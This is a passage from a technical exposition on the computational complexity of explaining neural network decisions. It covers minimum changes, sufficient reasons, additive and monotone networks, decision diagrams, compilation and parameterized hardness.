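To find the minimum change, the algorithm flips features from the top of the ranking until the sum falls below 0. This gives the minimum because the effects of the flips add up, so no other k flips lower the sum more than the top k do. In the example, flipping x₂ lowers the sum from 1 to −4, so the minimum change is one flip.

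To find a shortest sufficient reason, the algorithm instead fixes features in order of support, largest first. Flipping a free feature can weaken the decision only if its support is positive, and in the worst completion every such feature flips. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the positive supports outside it add up to at most z. In the example, z = 1 and the positive supports add up to 8. Fixing x₂ leaves 3, which is still more than z, and fixing x₁ as well leaves 0, so {x₂, x₁} is the shortest sufficient reason.

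With the supports in decreasing order, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, the two answers are:

minimum change = the smallest k with s₁ + … + sₖ > z

shortest length = the smallest k for which the positive supports among sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ add up to at most z

If no k satisfies the first condition, no change can flip the decision, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. For a decision of 0, the same method works with the signs reversed, except that a sum of exactly 0 is enough to flip the decision.

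The perceptron with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and bias −3 computes the same function as the four-feature ReLU network, so both should give the same answers. At (1,1,1,1), z = 3 and the supports are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The largest support only equals z, so a second flip is necessary and the minimum change is 2. Fixing x₁ leaves supports that add up to 3, which does not exceed z, so {x₁} is sufficient. Both answers match those for the ReLU network.

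The ranking also gives the deletion algorithm a good order in which to try features. The algorithm can return a longer reason than necessary if it tries them in a bad order, but for a perceptron, deleting features in order of increasing support always produces a shortest reason.

A reason that is easy to find may still be long. If a perceptron outputs 1 exactly when at least 500 of its 1,000 features are 1, every sufficient reason at the all-ones input has at least 500 features.

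### Additive networks

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small ReLU network and adds up the outputs. For a yes/no decision, it outputs 1 when

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0,

where fᵢ is the small network for feature i and β₀ is a constant. With Boolean features, each fᵢ takes only two values, fᵢ(0) and fᵢ(1). The model therefore computes the same function as a perceptron with weights fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(0) and bias β₀ + f₁(0) + … + fₙ(0). Running each small network twice gives these numbers, and the ranking does the rest, however deep the small networks are. The price is expressive power, since on Boolean inputs an additive model can compute only what a perceptron can. It can't, for example, detect whether exactly one of two features is 1.

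*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends this method to features with any fixed number of values. The algorithm runs each component on all its possible input values and ranks the features by how far each can lower the sum.

The method breaks down when a feature has too many values to try. A whole number with q binary digits can encode q yes/no facts, and ReLU neurons can extract the digits. For a whole number x between 0 and 2^q − 1, the leading digit is

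relu(x − 2^(q−1) + 1) − relu(x − 2^(q−1)).

Subtracting that digit's contribution and repeating the step gives the next digit. A small network with a single input can therefore evaluate a whole formula, so finding the network's lowest output is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that for such features, and for continuous ones, the sufficiency check is coNP-complete and the minimum-change problem is NP-complete, just as for ReLU networks in general. The shortest-reason problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for general networks but becomes easier here, where a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a SAT solver can solve it.

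Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned this into a practical algorithm for continuous features that may vary within a given distance of the input. It uses a verifier, a program that proves a property for all inputs in a region or finds a counterexample, in two stages:

1. For each feature, the verifier brackets the lowest output that the feature's small network can produce. A binary search narrows each bracket only until the features have a clear ranking, and the searches can run in parallel.
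2. A second binary search finds how many features from the top of the ranking are needed. Each step asks the verifier whether fixing the top m features is sufficient for the whole model.

The second stage takes about log₂ n calls on the whole model, or roughly ten for 1,000 features. The deletion algorithm would take 1,000 calls and guarantee only a subset-minimal reason. Binary search works because the top m + 1 features are sufficient whenever the top m are, and no other set of m features is sufficient if the top m are not. If two features have nearly the same effect, the first stage takes longer to separate them, but the number of calls grows at most in proportion to the size of the model's description.

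Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with deletion on three tabular datasets. For deletion, they tried the features either in their listed order or in an order based on how sensitive the output was to each feature.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
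| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm was faster on two datasets and slower on the third, where ranking the features used up the time saved in the later search. On CREDIT, deleting features in the sensitivity order gave reasons with an average of 3.82 features, compared with 3.76 for the shortest reasons.

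The researchers also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which took only 5 to 7 seconds. But sampling can miss a narrow dip in a component's output, so only 31 percent of the resulting sets on CREDIT and 25 percent on FICO HELOC were sufficient.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from 1 to 0. Every ReLU network with non-negative weights is monotone, whatever its biases, because raising a neuron's inputs never lowers its output. The four-feature network is an example. Designers usually have to build monotonicity in, because checking whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is coNP-hard.

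In a monotone network, the completion most likely to change a decision of 1 sets every free feature to 0, and the one most likely to change a decision of 0 sets them all to 1. Running the network once on that completion therefore shows whether a set is sufficient. For example, to check the set {x₂, x₃} at (1,1,1,1), we run the network on (0,1,1,0). The output is 0, so the set is not sufficient.

The deletion algorithm then needs only n runs of the network. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) introduced such an algorithm for any monotone classifier, including those with features that take more than two values. It treats the classifier as a black box and doesn't use its weights. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes, the algorithm keeps two copies of the input, a lower one and an upper one. To free a feature, it sets the feature to its lowest value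 in the lower copy and its highest value in the upper copy. If the classifier still gives both copies the same decision, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both. A mirror image of this procedure finds a subset-minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision.

Finding the smallest sets remains hard for monotone networks, because they can encode vertex cover. The vertex cover network from the robustness proof is monotone, since adding a vertex never uncovers an edge. As that proof showed, its minimum change at the all-zeros input is the size of the smallest vertex cover. At the all-ones input, the output is 1, and a set S is sufficient exactly when the output stays 1 after every feature outside S is set to 0. This happens exactly when S is a vertex cover, so the shortest sufficient reason also has the size of the smallest cover.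 For the triangle, both sizes are 2.

That network has negative weights in both layers, and their effects cancel. Both problems remain NP-complete for monotone networks, where all weights are non-negative. The earlier network with a neuron relu(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) for each edge is monotone, and its sufficient reasons at the all-zeros input are the vertex covers. Its minimum change at the all-ones input is the size of the smallest vertex cover, because the output becomes 0 only when every edge has an endpoint set to 0.

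Vertex cover is also hard to approximate beyond a certain point. A simple algorithm repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its endpoints to the cover. Since every cover must include at least one endpoint of each picked edge, the result is at most twice the optimal size. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant factor below 2. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The limit therefore holds without that assumption.

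The limit carries over to monotone networks because the reductions preserve sizes exactly. An algorithm that always estimated the minimum change or the shortest length within a factor of 1.99 would do the same for vertex cover. For networks built from graphs by these reductions, a factor of 2 is also achievable. The set cover network, which is monotone too, gives a stronger limit for monotone networks in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor, either for the minimum change at all zeros or for the shortest reason at all ones.

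Bassan and colleagues contrast additive networks with the monotone networks studied by Harzli and colleagues (2023). In a monotone network, it is easy to check a set of features but still hard to choose one. In an additive network with continuous features, choosing the set is easy, but checking it can be hard.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram tests one feature at each node, follows the branch for that feature's value, and ends at a leaf labelled 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues study free diagrams, in which no path tests the same feature twice. These include decision trees and the ordered diagrams that Shih and colleagues used for Bayesian network classifiers.

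The minimum change takes one pass from the leaves to the root. Let c(u) be the smallest number of flips that lead from node u to a leaf with the opposite decision. A leaf with the opposite label has c = 0, and a leaf with the original label has c = ∞. For a node u that tests feature i, let u₀ and u₁ be the nodes on its 0-branch and 1-branch. Then:

- if xᵢ = 1, c(u) is the smaller of c(u₁) and c(u₀) + 1
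- if xᵢ = 0, c(u) is the smaller of c(u₀) and c(u₁) + 1

Following the input's own branch requires no flips, and taking the other branch requires one. The value at the root is the minimum change. This is correct because each path tests a feature at most once, so no path requires both values of the same feature and no flip is counted twice. Features that a path does not test keep their original values.

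A diagram for x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) can test the features in order. If x₁ = 1, it outputs 1. Otherwise, it tests x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn, outputs 0 as soon as one is 0, and outputs 1 if all three are 1. At (1,1,1,1), the pass gives c = 1 at the nodes for x₄, x₃ and x₂, since flipping any one of these features leads to output 0. At the root, the 1-branch gives ∞ because it cannot reach output 0, and the 0-branch gives 1 + 1 because it requires flipping x₁ and one more feature, so the minimum change is 2.

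Checking whether a set S is sufficient is just as simple. The algorithm removes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and finds the leaves still reachable from the root. S is sufficient exactly when all of these leaves have the original label.

Finding a shortest sufficient reason is still NP-complete, even for decision trees. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by reducing from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a directed graph without cycles has a dominating set of at most k vertices. A dominating set contains, for every vertex v, either v itself or a vertex with an edge to v.

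The reduction numbers the vertices so that every edge goes from a lower number to a higher one, and it uses one feature per vertex. The tree tests the features from the highest number down until it finds a 0. If every feature is 1, it outputs 1. If the first 0 is at vertex v, it tests the features of the vertices with edges to v, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. These later tests never repeat a feature, because the vertices with edges to v have lower numbers than v.

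At the all-ones input, the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets:

- Suppose S is a dominating set. In any completion, the first vertex with value 0 is outside S, so some vertex in S has an edge to it. That vertex is 1, so the output is 1.
- Suppose S is not a dominating set. Then some vertex v is outside S, and so are all the vertices with edges to v. Setting v and every lower-numbered vertex outside S to 0, and all other features to 1, makes the tree stop at v, find only zeros, and output 0.

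Since the tree always tests features in decreasing order of their numbers, the problem is also NP-complete for ordered decision diagrams.

Approximation is hard here too. To encode set cover, we can create a vertex for each set and each element, with an edge from each set to the elements it contains. A starting vertex has an edge to every set. Every dominating set must contain the starting vertex, and adding a smallest set cover to it gives a smallest dominating set. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient reason for a decision tree whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest.

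Decision diagrams and perceptrons have different advantages:

| | Minimum change | Sufficiency check | Shortest reason | Counting completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Free decision diagram | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Monotone ReLU network | NP-complete | one run | NP-complete | #P-complete |
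| Any ReLU network | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage, so counting is less difficult for perceptrons than the table suggests. No such algorithm exists for ReLU networks unless P = NP, because it would distinguish a count of zero from a positive one and so decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

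### Binarized networks

Decision diagrams are useful for studying neural networks because a program can sometimes translate a network into one. Researchers call this compilation, and they have applied it mainly to binarized networks. Here, a binarized network is any network whose hidden neurons output 1 if their weighted sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Some authors also require the weights to be 1 or −1.

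On Boolean inputs, binarized networks are a special case of ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a common denominator makes them whole numbers without changing its output, so its sum z is always a whole number. Then

step(z) = relu(z + 1) − relu(z).

If z is 0 or more, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) = (z + 1) − z = 1. If z is −1 or less, both terms are 0. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace each step neuron, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other through its weights.

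Binarization alone does not make the questions easy. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, by Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, covers nine tasks, including finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason and finding a nearest input with the opposite decision. All nine have efficient algorithms for decision trees but are NP-hard for binarized networks. Another of the tasks is finding a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which is an input with as few 1s as possible that keeps the decision, and is different from a shortest sufficient reason.

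### Compiling a network by its partial sums

A compiler for a single neuron reads the features in a fixed order and keeps track of the partial sum. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have weight 1. The values (1,0) and (0,1) give the same partial sum, so the rest of the computation is identical and the diagram can use one node for both. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, at most W + 1 partial sums are possible after each feature. With n features, the diagram has at most about n(W + 1) nodes. Shi and colleagues give a version of this construction. For 256 features with weights between −10 and 10, the bound is about 656,000 nodes, compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs.

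The same idea works for a network with m neurons in its first layer if each node records m partial sums, one for each neuron. After the last feature, these sums determine everything the later layers receive, so one run of those layers gives the label of the leaf. If W is the largest total for any first-layer neuron, the diagram has at most about n(W + 1)ᵐ nodes. The construction also works for ordinary ReLU neurons and places no restriction on the weights of later layers.

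When m is fixed and the first-layer weights are small, the number of nodes is polynomial, and the bottom-up pass finds the minimum change in polynomial time. For n = 50 and W = 20, three first-layer neurons give at most about 463,000 nodes. With ten neurons, the bound rises to about 8 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the number of possible inputs.

Neither a small number of hidden neurons nor small weights alone is enough to make the minimum-change problem easy. The problem is NP-hard for the subset-sum networks from the robustness proofs, which have only two hidden neurons but large weights, and for the vertex cover networks, which have weights of 0 and −1 but need a hidden neuron for every edge.

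Large weights are an obstacle to compilation in general, not only to this method. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, note that some perceptrons have no ordered decision diagram of less than exponential size. Both questions can still be answered quickly for those perceptrons with the ranking method, so compiling them first would add exponential work to an easy problem. Chubarian and colleagues favour approximate compilation, which produces a smaller diagram that disagrees with the classifier on a small share of inputs. But such a diagram cannot guarantee a minimum change, because one wrong answer close to x can alter the result.

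Once a network is compiled into a decision diagram of polynomial size, a program can quickly check robustness and whether a given set of input variables is a sufficient reason. The second check lowers the problem of finding a shortest sufficient reason from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, but the problem is still NP-hard for ordered diagrams in general.

Diagrams compiled from very restricted networks can be an exception. Suppose a network has a fixed number of first-layer neurons and every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Features with the same weights and the same value in x are of the same type and are interchangeable, so only the number of fixed features of each type matters. The number of types is fixed, which leaves polynomially many cases to check. The polynomial has a high degree, though, because there can be 18 types even with two first-layer neurons.

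### Measurements on compiled networks

Practical compilers can handle more first-layer neurons than the general bound suggests, because many combinations of partial sums never occur or lead to the same function. Shi and colleagues compiled each neuron separately and combined the results. They used sentential decision diagrams, a generalization of ordered decision diagrams that can be exponentially smaller. Combining two diagrams with AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of combinations can still produce an exponentially large diagram.

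Their networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer applied a 3 × 3 filter and produced a 7 × 7 grid. The second applied a 2 × 2 filter and produced a 3 × 3 grid, from which a final neuron classified the image. The researchers trained the networks with sigmoid activations, then replaced them with step functions. Because each neuron had few inputs, an older compiler that handles arbitrary weights exactly was fast enough, even though its running time can grow as 2^(n/2) for a neuron with n inputs.

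One network distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74 percent accuracy, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. When the researchers kept these pixels and redrew the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0. The diagram also showed that, for most pixels, turning the pixel on could push the decision in only one direction. The network was close to monotone, except that this direction was not the same for all of these pixels, and a few other pixels could push the decision either way.

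The diagrams also made it possible to calculate the average minimum change over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. This counting problem is PP-hard even for one of the two decisions. The method starts with H₁, the set of all inputs that get the decision 1. H₂ contains the inputs that stay in H₁ after any single flip, and each later set is formed from the previous one in the same way. An input belongs to Hₖ exactly when its decision is 1 and its minimum change is at least k, so adding up the sizes of these sets gives the total minimum change over all inputs with decision 1. The same procedure handles decision 0.

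For the four-feature network, H₁ has nine inputs and H₂ has one, (1,1,1,1). The seven inputs with decision 0 all have a minimum change of 1. The total is 9 + 1 + 7 = 17, so the average over the 16 inputs is 17/16.

Shi and colleagues used this method to compare two networks that distinguished 1s from 2s. The networks had the same design and training data but started from different random weights.

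| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the compiled diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average minimum change, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest minimum change | 27 | 13 |
| Average minimum change, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but the average minimum change over all images is more than three times as large for Network 1 as for Network 2. Nearly all possible images look like random noise, so the averages for test images matter more in practice, and their ratio is about 1.7. Network 2 also had test images whose classification changed after a single pixel flipped. Because the comparison involves only two networks, it shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but not how often they do.

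In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues tested the partial-sum compiler on single neurons that read all 256 pixels. They rounded the weights to a given number of digits, since each extra digit makes the whole-number weights about ten times as large. Neurons with one-digit weights distinguished 0s from 1s with about 97.8 percent accuracy, and those with two-digit weights with 98.6 percent. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory in all ten trials.

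## How hardness depends on depth, size and noise

The partial-sum compiler handles networks that have few first-layer neurons and small weights, but it runs out of memory when the weights have many digits. How hard a network is to analyze may therefore depend on the number of inputs, neurons and layers, the length of the weights, and the pattern of connections. It is also unclear whether the hard networks stay hard when small random errors are added to their weights.

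Parameterized complexity studies how running time depends on one such measure, the parameter p, while the rest of the input may be large. The best outcome is an algorithm that takes f(p) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the input, c is a fixed number and f may grow quickly. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm that takes Nᵖ steps also runs in polynomial time for each fixed p, but is much slower. For N = 1,000 and p = 10, 2ᵖ · N is about a million steps, while Nᵖ is 10³⁰.

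Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with two graph problems. To find a vertex cover of at most k vertices, a program can pick an uncovered edge and try adding each of its endpoints. It stops after k additions, so it explores at most 2ᵏ branches. The clique problem is to find k vertices that are all joined to each other, and no known algorithm solves it in time where the exponent on the graph's size stays fixed as k grows. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as the clique problem in this sense. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain W[1] and probably harder problems too.

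Most complexity theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. This would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals per clause.

### Two hidden neurons

Checking robustness and finding shortest sufficient reasons are no harder for a network with one hidden neuron than for a perceptron. The network's final sum depends only on relu(z), where z is the hidden neuron's weighted sum. Since relu(z) never decreases as z increases, the output is either constant or a threshold on z.

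With two hidden neurons, the problems become hard, as the subset-sum networks from the robustness proofs show. For example, let s = 5x₁ + 8x₂ + 11x₃ + 17x₄, and let the network output 1 exactly when relu(s − t) + relu(t − s) = 0, which means that s equals the target number t. At the all-zero input, s = 0 and the output is 0 for every positive t. The answers to the two questions at that input depend on t:

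| t | Inputs with output 1 | Minimum change | Shortest sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | none | infinite | empty set |
| 24 | (1,1,1,0) | 3 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |
| 25 | (0,1,0,1) | 2 | {x₂}, {x₄} |

For t = 25, the network outputs 1 only when x₂ and x₄ are both 1, so fixing either at 0 guarantees output 0. For t = 23, the closest possible sums are 22 and 24, so the network is constant.

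Since subset sum is NP-complete, so is the minimum-change problem for networks with two hidden neurons, and the sufficiency check is coNP-complete.

This hardness arises only when the weights have many digits. In the example, the weights add up to 41, so a compiler has to distinguish at most 42 partial sums after each feature. With 50 features and 15-digit weights, nearly all of the 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ partial sums may be different.

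### The number of inputs

A network with few Boolean features is easy to analyse however many neurons it has. Running it on all 2ⁿ assignments to its n features gives the minimum change, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in n.

A table of these outputs also gives a shortest sufficient reason. The program first marks every set of features that flips the decision when all its members change. Then, for each feature i in turn, it marks every set containing i if the same set without i is marked. At the end, a set is marked exactly when changing some or all of its members flips the decision. The features outside a largest unmarked set form a shortest sufficient reason. For n = 30, the marking takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ steps, far fewer than comparing all 3ⁿ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of sets and completions.

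Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time to check robustness must grow exponentially with the number of features, n. The network that detects failed clauses has one feature per variable, so an algorithm that answered robustness queries in 2^(o(n)) times polynomial time would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

Having few inputs helps less when the inputs are real-valued. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a network with one hidden layer, d real inputs and no final threshold produces a positive output anywhere. Each hidden neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane. The hyperplanes of m neurons divide the input space into roughly mᵈ regions at most, and the network is linear on each region. An algorithm can therefore solve one linear program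 per region. With 100 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. With ten inputs, there can be about 2 × 10¹³ regions.

Froese and colleagues proved that this problem is W[1]-hard when d is the parameter. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d, so checking the regions one by one is close to optimal. Even approximating the largest output over a region described by linear constraints, to within any factor, is W[1]-hard.

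Their proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours, and asks for a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one real input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex. Suppose the red vertices have the labels 1 and 2, and the blue ones 4 and 8. The four possible sums, 5, 6, 9 and 10, are all different, so the sum of the two inputs identifies the pair. The network adds up two kinds of functions:

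- for each colour, a function with a narrow peak of height 1 at every label of that colour
- for each pair of colours, a function of the two inputs' sum, with a narrow peak of height 1 at the sum that belongs to each edge.

Three ReLUs are enough for each peak. For a peak at a with half-width δ, they compute

(relu(z − a + δ) − 2relu(z − a) + relu(z − a − δ)) / δ.

The total reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains a clique with all k colours. Otherwise, it stays at least 1 below that value. A suitable final bias makes the output positive in the first case and non-positive in the second.

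The contrast with Boolean features arises because one real input can select any of 1,024 vertices, which would take ten Boolean features. With k colours, that makes 10k features, and brute force takes 2^(10k) = 1,024ᵏ runs, one for each way to choose a vertex per colour. The amount of work is similar in both settings.

### The number of changes

Another possible parameter is the number k of features that may change. For any network, trying every change to at most k of the n features takes roughly nᵏ runs of the network. With 100 features, that is 166,750 runs for k = 3 and about 2 × 10¹³ for k = 10.

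Whether a better method exists depends on the network. For the vertex cover network, the branching algorithm takes about 2ᵏ times polynomial time. For the set cover network, the minimum change is the number of sets in the smallest cover, and finding a cover with at most k sets is W[2]-hard. That network has one hidden layer, so small changes can be hard to find even at that depth. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves the same W[2]-hardness for decision sets, which give one answer if all the conditions in any of several lists hold and the other answer otherwise.

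Limiting the length k of a sufficient reason helps even less. For k = 0, the problem is to decide whether the network is constant, which is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and weights of −1, 0 and 1. So unless P = NP, no algorithm for these networks runs in polynomial time for every fixed k.

For decision trees and ordered decision diagrams, it is easy to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, so a program can try all sets of at most k features in about nᵏ checks. The exponent probably has to grow with k here too, because finding a sufficient reason with at most k features is W[1]-hard for decision trees and W[2]-hard for ordered diagrams, as Ordyniak and colleagues showed in the 2024 version of their paper.

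### Depth

One hidden layer is enough for NP-completeness, so NP-completeness cannot be used to tell shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore compared networks of different depths, using k, the number of changes, as the parameter.

A variant of the W-hierarchy is based on majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The class W(Maj)[t] contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether some input with exactly k ones makes a given circuit of majority gates output 1. The circuit may have any fixed depth, but each path through it may contain at most t gates with many inputs.

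They prove that, for every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The problem is therefore in W(Maj)[10] for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and W(Maj)[11]-hard for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], the problem is harder for 36 layers than for 6. In general, it is harder for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3 if W(Maj)[3t + 8] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[3t + 7].

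The hardness proof simulates each majority gate with a pair of ReLUs, just as two ReLUs can replace a step neuron in a binarized network.

The circuits in W(Maj)[t] can be much deeper than 3t + 3, so the proof first flattens them. A path with t large gates passes through at most t + 1 groups of small gates. Replacing each group with an equivalent two-level circuit and adding one output gate gives a depth of t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3.

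To show that the problem belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7], the proof goes in the other direction and turns ReLUs into gates. After scaling, every value in the network is a whole number no larger than some bound S, and then

relu(z) = [z ≥ 1] + [z ≥ 2] + … + [z ≥ S],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One ReLU becomes S threshold gates, which a known construction converts into majority gates. For a network with six layers of 100 neurons and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the proof's bound is S = 101⁶, or about 10¹². This is polynomial for a fixed number of layers, though far too large to build.

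The conversion also requires short weights. Barceló and colleagues assume that the number of digits in each weight and bias is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons. Long weights would make S exponential, so the comparison does not cover the hard subset-sum networks.

This is only modest evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. Because of set cover, the minimum-change problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for either 6 or 36 layers, and trying all small changes takes about nᵏ runs at both depths. The theorem does not show a difference in running time between them, compare 6 layers with 12, or cover sufficient reasons. The separation also assumes that each class in the W(Maj)-hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before.

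### The pattern of connections

Many hard graph problems become easy on graphs with small treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and adding a vertex with any number of edges raises the treewidth by at most 1. Rank-width, a related measure, is at most 3 · 2^(w−1) for a graph of treewidth w and can also be small for dense graphs.

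Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding a minimum change and finding a shortest sufficient reason are both fixed-parameter tractable for Boolean circuits when the parameter is the circuit's rank-width. The circuits may contain AND, OR and NOT gates, and a fixed number of majority gates with arbitrary thresholds.

The proof expresses each question in a logic that can quantify over sets of gates. A set S is a sufficient reason if the output gate keeps its original value under every consistent assignment of gate values that agrees with the input on S. The length of this formula does not depend on the size of the circuit. An existing algorithm finds a smallest set that satisfies such a formula, and it is a fixed-parameter algorithm with the rank-width and the formula's length as parameters. The alternation of "there is" and "for every" that makes the general problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete is part of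 the fixed formula, so it does not prevent an efficient algorithm when the rank-width is small.

The theorem applies to some ReLU networks. The vertex cover network is equivalent to a circuit with one OR gate per edge and a final AND gate. Without the AND gate, the circuit is the original graph with an extra vertex in the middle of each edge, and it has the same treewidth. Both questions are therefore easy for vertex cover networks built from tree-like graphs of any size.

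For ReLU networks in general, the connections are a much poorer guide to hardness, because the weights also carry information. The subset-sum network has treewidth at most 2, since removing its two hidden neurons leaves no connections, yet the minimum-change problem is NP-hard. Rank-width is even less informative. Any fully connected layered network has rank-width 1, because all neurons in a layer have the same neighbours.

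Using the theorem requires translating the network's arithmetic into gates. A simple circuit that adds n numbers of b bits each resembles a grid of n rows and b columns, whose treewidth is the smaller of n and b. Long weights therefore produce circuits that are far from tree-like.

Majority gates avoid this problem for some binarized networks. If a hidden neuron has weights of −1, 0 and 1 and outputs only 0 or 1, it can be replaced by a single majority gate with a suitable threshold, plus NOT gates for the negative weights. For any fixed number of such neurons, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for both questions. A ReLU neuron with the same weights can output any whole number up to n, so simulating it may take n majority gates, and the theorem no longer applies.

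### Finding a smaller network inside a network

Explanations can also refer to neurons instead of input features. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies several problems of this kind, including finding a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input when all other neurons are deleted. Checking a proposed set takes one run of the network, as it does for baseline sufficient reasons, so the problem is in NP. If the set must reproduce the output on every input, the problem asks whether there is a set that works for all inputs, which has the pattern of Σ₂ᵖ.

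Adolfi and colleagues reduce the clique problem to the version with a single given input. Their network has one input neuron, one neuron per vertex of the graph, one per edge and one output neuron. The input neuron activates every vertex neuron. An edge neuron outputs 1 only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present, and the output neuron outputs 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active. A set of k vertices has that many edges between them only if it forms a clique. The smallest possible set of neurons therefore contains k vertex neurons, k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, and the input and output neurons. For k = 3, that is eight neurons.

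The network has four layers, one input, and weights of 0 and 1, and its largest bias depends only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when parameterized by the number of layers, the number of inputs, the weights, the biases and the size of the smaller network combined. It is fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by the total number of neurons, but only because an algorithm can then try every subset.

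### Random errors in the weights

Some hard networks depend on exact numbers. In the subset-sum example, changing t from 25 to 24 or 23 changes the answer to both questions, and small errors in long weights would have a similar effect. If all hard networks were this sensitive, a little noise might make both questions easy to answer.

Smoothed analysis examines this possibility. An adversary chooses the worst input, random noise changes it slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

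Noise does not remove the hardness for ReLU networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, starts with weights and biases between −1 and 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). This leaves roughly the first 11 binary digits of a weight intact. Noise of this size would destroy most of the information in the 50-digit weights of a subset-sum network, so Soltanalian uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas instead.

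Each clause gets four ReLUs. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the values of its literals, where a negated variable has the value 1 − x. Three of the neurons compute relu(ℓⱼ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3. The fourth computes relu((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3) and has output weight −1. On Boolean inputs, a clause contributes the following to the output:

| True literals | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Total |
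|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The output is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum, because Soltanalian proves that rounding each entry to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, never lowers the output. For example, if every variable is 1/2, each clause contributes −1/6.

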